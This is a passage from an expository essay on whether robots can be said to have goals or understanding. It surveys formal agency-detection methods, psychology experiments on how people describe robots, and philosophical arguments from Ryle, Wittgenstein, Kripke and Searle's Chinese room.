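These results assume that the robot could have followed any policy, however much memory it needed. Without this assumption, a uniquely optimal policy need not be deterministic, as McGregor and colleagues show with a version of the absent-minded driver puzzle. A motorway has endlessly many identical exits. The driver needs the second one, but she can't remember whether she has passed any. If she drives on at each exit with probability *p*, she succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1/2. So among policies that use no memory, the uniquely best one is to toss a coin at each exit.

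Updating the description also fails. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated description is that she believes the next exit is the right one. She still tosses her coin, although someone with that belief would do better to take the exit with probability 0.9 than with probability 0.5. McGregor and colleagues construct a similar failure for machines with a larger fixed number of memory states. A description that fits a real robot at one moment may therefore not fit it at the next, even if we update the description correctly.

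### Goals against simple rules

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to rank descriptions of a system. It compares the hypothesis that the system is a "device", which follows a rule from inputs to outputs, with the hypothesis that it is an "agent", which chooses actions to achieve a goal. This is consistent with the point that intentional and mechanical descriptions aren't rivals, because the method only compares short summaries used for prediction. "It turns right at walls" and "it is heading for the blue balloon" predict different movements, but some mechanism produces the movements in either case.

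Let *D* be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the devices under consideration, and *G* their probability averaged over all the goals. If each hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/2, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = *G* / (*D* + *G*).

The averages can give more weight to simpler descriptions. A description that takes *n* bits to write down has weight 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The playback machine's supposed goal of making exactly those movements then has no advantage over the plain mechanical description, because the goal takes about as long to write down as the movements themselves.

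Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moved around a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The devices could respond only to the square in front and to the last move, which still allowed about 10<sup>14</sup> rules. The agents headed for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the results favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. They favoured an agent by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon, and by nearly 100,000 to one when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to get to, so the triangle was unlikely to reach it by accident, even by an inefficient route.

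In another run, the triangle headed towards one balloon, then turned away and went to another. If agents had to keep the same goal throughout, a device explained this path better by a factor of about a trillion. If agents could occasionally change goals, an agent explained the same path better by a factor of several hundred trillion. The result depends on which agents and devices the observer has thought of. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

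Simplicity can also favour goal descriptions over mechanical ones only to a limited extent, because "work out the quickest way to the blue balloon and take it" is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. An observer who allows every computable device has to include one that follows this rule, and its description is longer than the statement of the goal only by the length of a planning program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising rules that take a long time to compute, which makes this device less competitive with the goal description.

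They count a thermostat as a borderline case, because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state. The network that AlphaGo used to choose its moves also responds mechanically to its input, the board, but a full description of the network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The household robot's network seems similar.

McGregor and colleagues doubt that this approach can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. Their theorem shows that fitting the behaviour isn't enough, but it leaves open whether the shorter of two fitting descriptions is better. Orseau and colleagues' comparison requires only that the shorter one is better, although how short a description is depends on the language the observer uses.

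### Changing what an action achieves

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently and it had a chance to find this out. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does not meet this condition, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. They argue that a method that looks only at what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent that is trying to stop the water.

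In their example, a mouse on the middle of three squares can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Trying to go right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left gets it with probability 0.3. An experimenter then starts putting the cheese on the right only one time in ten and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to going left, that is evidence that it had been going right in order to get the cheese.

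The experimenter can also find out which things the mouse wants for their own sake. If she changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, a mouse that wants only the cheese will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means. She can also make the mouse's choices have no effect at all. If moving the cheese still changes what the mouse does, the cheese must be influencing it in some way unrelated to what its choices achieve.

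Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these correctly identify the decisions and goals in a system under certain assumptions, including that any agents always do the best they can under each new arrangement and that the experimenter can alter every relevant mechanism. These are strong assumptions for a real robot, which may fail to adapt because it learns poorly rather than because it has no goal.

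A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn the heater on in a cold room if someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about most machines trained by reward. The training process adapts, but the trained policy generally doesn't once training is over.

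By this standard, moving the cup where the household robot can see it is a weak test, because a fixed rule can respond to whatever the cameras show. A stronger test would be to reverse the wheels, so that the forward command sends the robot backwards. The robot would presumably pass if it noticed the problem and reversed its commands. If it kept driving away from the kitchen, any goal would seem to belong to the training process at least as much as to the robot.

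*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on this one and calls the property "functional agency", to distinguish it from agency that involves experience. A robot that compensated for its reversed wheels would have some functional agency, whether or not it felt anything.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

The test in *Discovering Agents* determines only whether something is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a score for how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

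Their mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and goes towards it 80% of the time. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random policy that would achieve it. The policy that best predicts this mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the mouse's actual choice, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

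(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its choices are just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a mouse that runs away could be given a negative score instead.

A system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect, so the household robot can't be goal-directed towards the weather. The approach in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) doesn't exclude such cases. It interprets a machine's internal states as beliefs, and even a machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as influencing its surroundings.

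The score's main weakness as evidence for goals is that it compares the goal only with chance. A thermostat that made a thousand correct choices between on and off could score as much as 693 for keeping the room warm, a thousand times the mouse's maximum. This would be overwhelming evidence that the thermostat isn't behaving randomly, but a simple rule predicts its choices as well as the goal does. If the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the best score over a set of candidate goals, and adding candidates can never lower the result.

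### The robot that shoots at blue things

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, Scott Alexander describes a robot with a camera and a laser. Its program moves it forward, sweeps the camera around, and fires at any part of the image where the blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would conclude that the robot wants to get rid of blue things. Alexander then imagines covering the camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist or correct for the lens, and it starts shooting at yellow things. In his view, the robot was only ever carrying out its program, not trying to reduce the amount of blue.

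This example shows how an observer who hasn't read the program should weigh this evidence. All its numbers are invented, because Alexander gives no probabilities. The last three columns of the table give the chance that the robot fires.

| Account of the robot | Starting probability | At a blue object, no lens | At a yellow object, through the lens | The same, after a chance to learn about the lens |
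|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fires when a threshold is passed | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It wants less blue, and knows what the lens does | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| It wants less blue, and believes what the camera shows | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 |

Suppose the observer first watches the robot shoot twenty blue objects without the lens. Each account gives this a probability of 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.36, so the odds between the threshold and the goal remain even, as they would after twenty thousand objects. But a comparison with chance would have made the goal look very well supported, because all three accounts give the twenty shots a probability about 376,000 times higher than a coin toss does.

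Then the lens goes on, and the robot shoots a yellow object. This is 19 times as likely if the robot is responding to a threshold as it is if the robot wants less blue and knows what the lens does. But the robot could also want less blue and mistakenly think the object is blue. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of this shot gives 0.475 for the threshold and 0.02 + 0.095 = 0.115 for the two goal accounts together, or odds of about 4 to 1 in favour of the threshold. After three yellow objects the odds are almost exactly 5 to 1, and they can't go any higher, however many more the robot shoots, because the threshold and the false belief predict exactly the same thing.

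To tell them apart, the observer needs evidence that ought to correct the belief. Suppose she puts the lens on a hinge and lets the robot watch yellow objects turn blue as the lens comes down and yellow again as it goes up. A robot that wants less blue and learns from what it sees should then not fire when the lens is down, though the table includes a one-in-five chance that it doesn't learn. If the robot fires anyway, the odds in favour of the threshold rise from 5 to 1 to about 24 to 1. If it doesn't fire, they become about 3 to 1 in favour of the goal. Alexander's robot would fire, because its program doesn't use what it has learned. He makes the same point with a grey projector that casts a blue hologram. Even after being taught how projectors work, the robot keeps shooting at the hologram and ignores the projector.

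Someone defending the goal description could say that no evidence will ever change the robot's trust in its camera. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai imagines such a robot, which represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change the cell's colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. It is designed to behave exactly as Alexander's robot does, so no experiment on their behaviour could tell the two apart, although inspecting their insides would reveal a model of the world in only one. Adding a belief that no evidence can change to the threshold rule makes the description longer without helping to predict what the robot will do.

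A believer in the threshold can make the same kind of change. If the robot had not fired, she could have added "unless the lens is down" to the rule, and later "unless the lamp is tinted" and "unless it's a reflection". If each exception took ten bits to write down, each would divide the rule's weight by 1,024. The statement that the robot wants less blue and learns from what it sees would stay the same length and, unlike a list of past exceptions, would also predict how the robot will respond to the next trick.

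### The instruction as one more input

Some goal can be found to fit any behaviour, so the owner's claim that her robot wants the red cup gets little support from fitting what the robot has done. The claim gets more support if it is much shorter than any rule that predicts the robot equally well, if it correctly predicts what the robot does in situations nobody had in mind when making the claim, and if the robot changes its behaviour appropriately when someone changes what its actions achieve.

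None of this would show that the robot understands the sentence "bring me the red cup". In the framework of McGregor and colleagues, the sentence is one of the possible inputs. If we replaced every sentence with a number in the description of the robot and its surroundings, all the theorems would still hold, and the probabilities and scores in the other approaches would stay the same. Changing the instruction is also an intervention and can test practical understanding, but these methods would treat it the same way as a change in the lighting.

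McGregor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework can't distinguish between beliefs that describe the same state of the world in different ways, such as believing that there are seven biscuits in a jar and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. It also can't distinguish looking for the red cup from looking for the oldest cup if they are always the same cup, although the owner's sentence describes the cup only as red.

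## Experiments on how people describe robots

The owner says that her robot wants the red cup without first comparing the lengths of rival descriptions or reversing the robot's wheels to see what it does. Psychologists have studied what prompts people to talk this way. Because they are studying the speaker rather than the machine, they can use a very simple robot in their experiments.

### Children and a Lego robot

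In *Does it "want" or "was it programmed to..."?*, Levy and Mioduser (2007) studied six children aged five and six at a school in Israel. Over five sessions about a week apart, each child explained what a small Lego robot was doing. The children also programmed the robot by dragging icons on a screen to pair something it could sense with something it could do.

In the first task, the robot followed a torch out of a dark cave, which takes only one pairing, going forward when the sensor detects light. In the second, it travelled round the edge of a sheet of white paper on a dark rug, which takes two pairings, going forward on light and turning left on dark. Levy and Mioduser classed the children's descriptions as technological (mechanical, in the terms used here), psychological, or a combination. They had recordings of five children for these tasks, three of whom gave purely mechanical descriptions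 of the robot leaving the cave. None gave a purely mechanical description of the robot on the paper; three descriptions were purely psychological and two were combined. One girl, Naomi, said that the robot didn't know what the white was, that it was looking at the white all the time, and that it didn't want to see the rug.

Levy and Mioduser think the children changed their language because the second task was too hard for them. Without help, children of this age could work out one pairing but not two. A goal sums up several rules in a short phrase, so a child who can't separate the rules can still say what is regular about the behaviour. The children knew that the robot was a machine, and described it as one when they could follow its workings. Dennett's chess player is in much the same position, but the workings she can't follow are those of a whole chess program.

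The interviewer could get children to return to mechanical language by asking about something they had left out, such as what happened when the robot got to the rug. After questions like this, 19 of 22 descriptions were purely mechanical and none was purely psychological. Without such help, only 7 of 21 were purely mechanical.

Levy and Mioduser acknowledge that six children is a very small sample. The helpful questions were also about conditions and actions, which invites answers in those terms. Before the children saw the robot on the paper, they had done a programming task called "Scaredy-cat", in which they taught the robot to be afraid of the torch, so some of the emotional language may have come from the adults. Difficulty also can't be the only influence, because purely psychological descriptions became rarer in the last two tasks, although these needed more rules. Levy and Mioduser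 attribute this to the children's growing experience of programming.

### A cook called Ellis

Adults can judge a robot's behaviour much as they judge a person's, at least when the experimenters supply the descriptions. Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, showed 90 university students in Sweden eight pictures of a cook called Ellis, with captions such as "Ellis mops the floor" or "Ellis burns the cake". Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was from 1 to 7, and the average was 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. They thought the person had slightly more control over what happened (4.61 against 4.08). They also rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, and most of these ratings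 were similar for the person and the robot.

Although the overall averages were nearly equal, the students rated good behaviour as more intentional in the person, by 5.40 to 5.00. They must therefore have rated bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot, by roughly 3.3 to 2.9. (The paper gives the direction of this second difference both ways, but only this one fits its averages.) Similarly, they found a conscious goal a more plausible cause of the burnt cake when the robot burnt it, by 2.3 to 1.4. Thellman and colleagues suggest that people may see humanoid robots as more malevolent than humans. But 2.3 is well below the middle of the scale, so few students can have thought that the robot burnt the cake on purpose. They may have found it harder to imagine a machine having an accident.

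Thellman and colleagues conclude that the students took very similar stances towards the robot and the person. The design made this result fairly easy to get. Each student saw only one version of Ellis, so a 5 for the robot could have meant "quite intentional, for a robot". Some of the captions described a state of mind, such as being happy to be in the kitchen, and the list of causes didn't include a program or a faulty motor. The ratings show that people apply the vocabulary of goals to a robot in an orderly way, treating mopping as intentional and breaking a glass as an accident, much as they do for a person, but they don't show that the students would have chosen that vocabulary themselves.

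### One slider, two sentences

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) did offer a choice between mechanical and mental explanations. Their questionnaire, InStance, has 34 stories, each told in three photographs of the humanoid robot iCub. A slider below the photographs has a sentence at each end. One explains the robot's behaviour mechanically, for example by a malfunction or a calibration, and the other explains it by a mental state such as curiosity or a desire. Scores run from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

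The average for 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanical side. Marchesi and colleagues also report that this is significantly above zero, but that is a weak result, because no score can be below zero and a few mental answers would raise the average. The spread is more informative. The averages for single stories ranged from 10 to 78. Of the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards the mechanical sentences overall and 27 towards the mental ones. Their answers also clustered near the ends of the slider, so the average doesn't represent a typical answer.

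Participants seem to have favoured mental descriptions more when the photographs included people. The thirteen stories with one or two people average about 50, and the other twenty-one about 35. Nine stories came out on the mental side, and eight of those have exactly one person in them. Marchesi and colleagues say they found no difference between stories with and without people, but they analysed whether the answers to such stories rose and fell together across participants and didn't compare the averages. The difference in averages is only suggestive, because each story also has its own pair of sentences, and in some stories the mental sentence may simply have been the better description. An experiment could test whether a person's presence makes a robot seem more purposeful by adding or removing the person and keeping everything else the same.

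Later experiments have varied what the robot does. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* (2021) compared humanlike with mechanical behaviour and reported that the widening of people's pupils, a sign of mental effort, predicted how sensitive they were to hints of humanness in the robot.

A more basic problem is that the slider treats the two kinds of explanation as opposites. An engineer may think that iCub turned its head both because a motor turned it and because it was looking for the ball. She would have to put the slider somewhere in the middle, as would someone who accepts neither explanation. Marchesi and colleagues also tried the questionnaire with a human in place of iCub, but participants found it very strange because nobody explains a person's behaviour by motor calibration. They therefore have no human score to compare with the robot's 41.

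### The wording of an explanation

The way a question is asked can greatly change the answer. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, describe an experiment by Fiala and colleagues in which people given the choice preferred to say that a robot "identified" the location of a box, which doesn't imply a mental state, rather than that it "knew" the location. Thellman and Ziemke also cite Fussell and colleagues for the point that people who have just described a robot's behaviour in mental terms may deny, when asked directly, that the robot has a mind.

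De Graaf and Malle (2019), in *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, let people explain a robot's behaviour in their own words and then studied the wording. Suppose a robot's owner says it went to the kitchen "because it thought the cup was there". The verb "thought" attributes a mental state to the robot. If she says "because the cup was there", she mentions no mental state, but she still seems to be giving the robot's reason for going, and the explanation works only if the robot had some information about the cup. "Because the wheels turned" gives only a cause. Counting only words like "think" and "want" would miss explanations like "because the cup was there".

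Whoever classifies the explanations has to judge whether a speaker meant to credit the robot with a reason, because the grammar doesn't settle it. "The heating came on because the room was cold" has the same form, and most people who say it aren't crediting the heating with a reason.

Researchers have used so many methods that their results are hard to combine. A systematic review by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (2022), found considerable differences in how studies describe and measure the attribution of mental states to robots. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for good questionnaires on whether humanoid robots have, or seem to have, minds. They screened 501 papers, kept 11, and concluded that there was still no standard questionnaire. The scores of 4.16 out of 7 for Ellis and 41 out of 100 for iCub therefore can't be put on one scale.

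### Meaning it, pretending, and finding it useful

Even a perfect questionnaire would not settle what a person means when she says of a robot, "it wants the cup". She may believe it literally, she may be pretending, as people do with puppets, or she may have no view about the robot's desires and talk this way because it helps her guess where the robot will go next.

A *folk-ontological stance* is what an ordinary person believes about whether a robot's mental states exist. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) sorts the possible stances by drawing on philosophers' debates over whether the entities in scientific theories are real. The answers in the last column are invented.

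| Stance | What the speaker believes | "Does it really want the cup?" |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | The robot has the desire | "Yes." |
| Eliminativism | Robots have no mental states | "No, it's a machine." |
| Agnosticism | Nothing either way | "I've no idea." |
| Reductionism | Something that isn't mental makes the sentence true | "Yes, in that its program is steering it towards the cup." |
| Fictionalism | The desire exists within a story | "In our game, yes." |

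Datteri leaves instrumentalism out of this list because it is a decision rather than a belief. The instrumentalist chooses to speak of desires in order to predict and explain, much as people accept a premise for the sake of argument. She could also be an eliminativist, saying "it wants the cup" while believing that robots have no desires.

Datteri disagrees with Thellman and Ziemke about whether people can attribute a mental state without taking a view on whether it is real. Thellman and Ziemke think they obviously can, since anyone watching a Donald Duck cartoon attributes anger to Donald while knowing that he has no mental states. Datteri replies that researchers hardly ever define "attribution", and that it can't consist in saying certain words or ticking certain boxes. On a definition he considers plausible, attributing a desire to a robot already involves a commitment about whether the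 desire is real. Much of the disagreement is about the word "attribution", which Thellman and Ziemke use for a way of describing and predicting behaviour, and Datteri uses for something much closer to belief. But Datteri seems right that researchers are too quick to infer what people believe from what they say or which boxes they tick.

Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer developed the idea of pretence in *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023). They propose that people treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, roughly as an audience treats a puppet. The audience sees that the wood and cloth depict a character, and responds to the character. Similarly, a visitor can greet a robot politely and a minute later ask where its off switch is, without being confused about what it is. This could also explain why people describe a robot in mental terms, referring to the character,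 and then deny that the machine has a mind.

The proposal suits iCub, which has a face and eyes, better than it suits a robot with two arms and a lift on a wheeled base, and it suits conversation better than errands. An actor pouring from an empty teapot only pretends to serve tea, but the household robot actually brings the cup. An owner who steps aside because the robot "wants to get past" is predicting how a heavy machine in her hallway will move, whatever else she may be imagining. We can't tell from Naomi's words whether she was playing or meant them literally.

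An experimenter could try to find out whether a speaker uses goal language to predict the robot's route, as a pretence, or literally by changing the circumstances. If the robot had a screen that always showed which room it would enter next, a speaker who used goal language only to predict its route would need it less. A speaker who was pretending might drop it when a technician seriously asked her what was wrong with the machine. A speaker who meant it literally should keep using it in both cases, though habit could produce the same result.

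### Whether goal language helps people predict

Thellman and Ziemke say that researchers often confuse four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps people predict what a robot will do. The experiments with Ellis and iCub are about what people ascribe to robots. Thellman and Ziemke considered the fourth question central to the intentional stance, and said in 2019 that researchers had largely failed to test it.

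Some researchers recommend adapting the false-belief test that psychologists use with children. In one possible version, a household robot sees a red cup on the counter and goes off to charge. While it is away, someone puts the cup in a cupboard. The owner then asks for the cup, and an observer has to say where the robot will look first. She will say the cupboard if she predicts from where the cup really is, and the counter if she predicts from what the robot believes. If the robot's information were correct, both ways of predicting would give the same answer, so the test couldn't distinguish them.

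Predicting a robot's behaviour is harder than predicting a person's, because the observer may not know what the robot can perceive. It might have a camera facing backwards, or a link to another camera in the kitchen. Her errors would show where goal language misleads people about a particular machine, which would be useful to anyone who has to work beside it. Her correct predictions would be harder to interpret, because she might have thought "it believes the cup is on the counter" or "nobody has updated the stored location", and the test would count both as correct. To show that goal language itself helps, an experimenter would have to test whether people who describe the robot in terms of beliefs predict its behaviour better and faster than people who have learned a mechanical description of it.

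Thellman and Ziemke knew of no evidence that believing in a robot's mental states affects how well people predict its behaviour. Datteri replies that this lack of evidence is a good reason to investigate. He also expects these beliefs to affect how humanlike a robot seems. Someone who thinks that people really have desires, but that a robot's "desires" are only states of its program, will probably find the robot less humanlike than someone who thinks both really have desires.

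When ordinary people say that a robot knows something, they may not mean anything about experience. Thellman and Ziemke report that Gray, Gray and Wegner found people willing to credit robots with memory, planning and thought, but not with fear, pain or pleasure. Sytsma and Machery, by contrast, found that people denied robots only states that feel good or bad to the one who has them, such as pain and anger, and not smelling a banana or seeing red. On either result, an owner could sincerely say that her robot knows where the cup is and still think that it feels nothing when it finds the cup.

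We can't tell from these answers whether the robot has goals or understands anything, however many people agree on them. All five children whose descriptions of the robot on the paper were recorded used some psychological language, but the robot's program had just two rules.

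## Whether carrying out rules can be understanding

It is easy to see that a program with two rules is only following them. This is much harder to see in a network with billions of trained numbers, but the network also does only what its mechanism makes it do. One way to examine whether following a mechanism could ever amount to understanding is to have a person do the machine's work, because we can ask her what she understood.

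### Chess by instruction

In a 1948 report called *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing described a "paper machine", a person with paper, a pencil and an eraser who carries out written instructions exactly. He had written such instructions for playing chess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the Chinese room points out that the operator doesn't need to know the game. Somebody passes her a slip of paper that reads "N-KB3", she works through the steps, and she passes back another string of characters. She may not know that these are moves, or even that chess exists.

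Turing also tried it out. In his somewhat idealised account, a rather poor chess player in one room plays against either another poor player or the paper machine in a second room, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing advised choosing an operator who was both a mathematician and a chess player, but only for speed.

Suppose an operator who has never heard of chess wins a game by following instructions. Her opponent was certainly playing chess, and it would be odd to say that nobody beat him. But she didn't choose her moves because they threatened his king, and if he asked her to explain one, she could only point to a line in the instructions. She can respond correctly to any move without any of the moves meaning anything to her. Philosophers later argued about whether something other than the operator in a room like hers could have the understanding she lacks, though their example used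 Chinese instead of chess.

### Instructions for using instructions

The operator does understand the language of her instructions, and she can't have got all of that understanding from further instructions. Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, built an argument on this point in "Knowing How and Knowing That", a lecture from the mid-1940s, against the view that people act intelligently by first considering a rule and then following it. People can consider rules well or badly. A cook whose chips are burning, for example, may recall a sound but irrelevant rule about sauces. If choosing the right rule always required consulting another rule first, no one could ever begin to act intelligently.

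Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of an instruction manual to argue that some skills must work without instructions. Someone who follows the manual has to know what a screw is and how to use a screwdriver. If every skill needed instructions, she would need further instructions for applying the instructions, and so on without end. Ryle called the ability to act intelligently without consulting a rule "knowing how", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he took it to be logically prior to considering rules. Small, in *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How*, quotes Ryle's remark that applying a rule is "a proper exercise of intelligence" but not a process of considering propositions.

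A computer escapes the regress because, at the lowest level, it doesn't consult anything. The pattern of voltages that makes up an instruction opens some circuits and closes others. Jason Stanley proposed in *Know How* (2011) that automatic mechanisms stop the regress in people too. He holds that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts, and that these mechanisms can put the facts to use without the person first considering them. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that this can't account for skilful action. This seems plausible, because a mechanism that brings the right fact to bear at the right moment is already doing much of what we admire in a skill.

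So the fact that the household robot's network never looks up what "cup" means before acting doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding. People usually don't look up meanings before acting either, and they couldn't always do so. But the regress argument leaves open whether understanding can be based on a set of switches.

### What is 68 plus 57?

Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished following a rule from behaving in a way that happens to fit one. In his notes on the foundations of mathematics, he imagined a calculating machine that had come into existence by accident and that multiplies 25 by 20 when an animal walks over its keys. The result fits the rule for multiplication, but we may well hesitate to say that the machine or the animal was following that rule.

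A person who follows a rule can make mistakes, but it is hard to say what makes them mistakes. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learning to keep adding two does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. His answers are consistent with the examples he practised, because those all used smaller numbers. If the teacher gives him a second rule for interpreting the first, he can interpret that in his own way too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that this grasp shows in what people with a common training and practice do.

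In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke turned this into an argument about addition. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57;

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

Every sum she has done so far fits both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. Suppose somebody now asks her for 68 + 57. If she has always meant plus by "+", she should say 125, but if she meant quus, she should say 5. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about her determines which she meant.

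Her past answers don't settle whether she meant addition or quaddition, since they fit both. She may have told herself that to add two heaps is to put them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. A more promising reply is that she is disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't extend far enough, because some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions also include her mistakes. If she tends to forget to carry the one, she will say 115, and a description of what she tends to say doesn't show that this answer is wrong.

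Kripke argues that a machine does no better. Take an adding machine that stores each number in eight binary digits, so it can hold only 0 to 255. Given 68 and 57, it shows 125, but given 200 and 100, it shows 44, because it drops the 256 that doesn't fit. One engineer says the machine adds, and that this sum is too big for it. Another says it was built for arithmetic that starts again at 256, like a clock with 256 hours, and that 44 is correct. They agree about what every transistor does. Any real machine is finite, so it will depart from addition somewhere.

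Machines also break down. If a worn gear makes a machine show 5 whenever either number reaches 57, we would normally call it a broken adder. But Kripke points out that a designer could have wanted this result and relied on the gear to slip. When we call the machine broken, we appeal to what its designer meant it to compute, and the sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the designer meant that.

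The same question comes up if someone asks the household robot for the red cup and it brings a red beaker. It may have misapplied "cup", or it may have correctly applied a word that, for this robot, also covers beakers. Its wiring and tendencies are the same either way.

One could reply that plus is simpler than quus, in line with Orseau and colleagues' preference for shorter descriptions. Kripke answers that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic doubts that there is any such fact. In the solution he finds in Wittgenstein, we are entitled to say the woman means plus as long as her answers agree closely enough with other people's. It isn't clear whether a machine could qualify this way. An ordinary adding machine can agree with us about sums, but it doesn't accept correction or correct anyone else, and both seem to be part of the practice. The sceptic's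 argument applies as much to people as to machines, so anyone who wants to use it only against the robot has to find a fact about people that answers the sceptic and that the robot lacks.

### The Chinese room

John Searle thought that each of us knows such a fact from our own case, because we know what our words mean. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he responded to computer programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In a story of this kind, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. A program could work out that he didn't eat it, though this isn't in the story, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle was arguing against *strong AI*, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands.

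Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching the characters in one batch with those in another, purely by their shapes, and for handing certain characters back. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and the characters he returns his answers, but he doesn't know this. Eventually his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way. Anyone reading the two sets of answers would think them equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

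The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle wrote that the same arguments would apply to Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, a program that carried out typed commands to move blocks in a simulated scene, and to any other program that simulates human mental abilities. If he followed SHRDLU's rules by hand, a command such as "pick up the red block" would reach him as a row of squiggles, and he would look up which squiggles to send out.

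Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for thinking. He accepted that machines can think, because he held that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think too. In 1984 he gave a broader argument for his conclusion, with the premises that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that form alone isn't enough for content. He used the Chinese room to support the last premise.

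### A second mind in the same head

The first premise is about anything that runs the program, but the second is only about Searle. According to the *systems reply*, he is just one part of the system that runs the program, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of characters, and the system as a whole understands Chinese.

Anatoly Dneprov had already imagined something similar in his 1961 story "The Game". In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations and passing binary numbers to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The protagonist concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. A defender of the systems reply could say that the students as a single system knew some Portuguese.

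Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and even leave the room and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that the system doesn't understand either, because it is only a part of him.

This last step is weak, since part of a person can do things that the whole person can't. Jack Copeland's example is that parts of our brains solve the equations that enable us to catch a cricket ball, although most people who can catch one couldn't solve those equations. So the system might understand Chinese even if the man who contains it doesn't.

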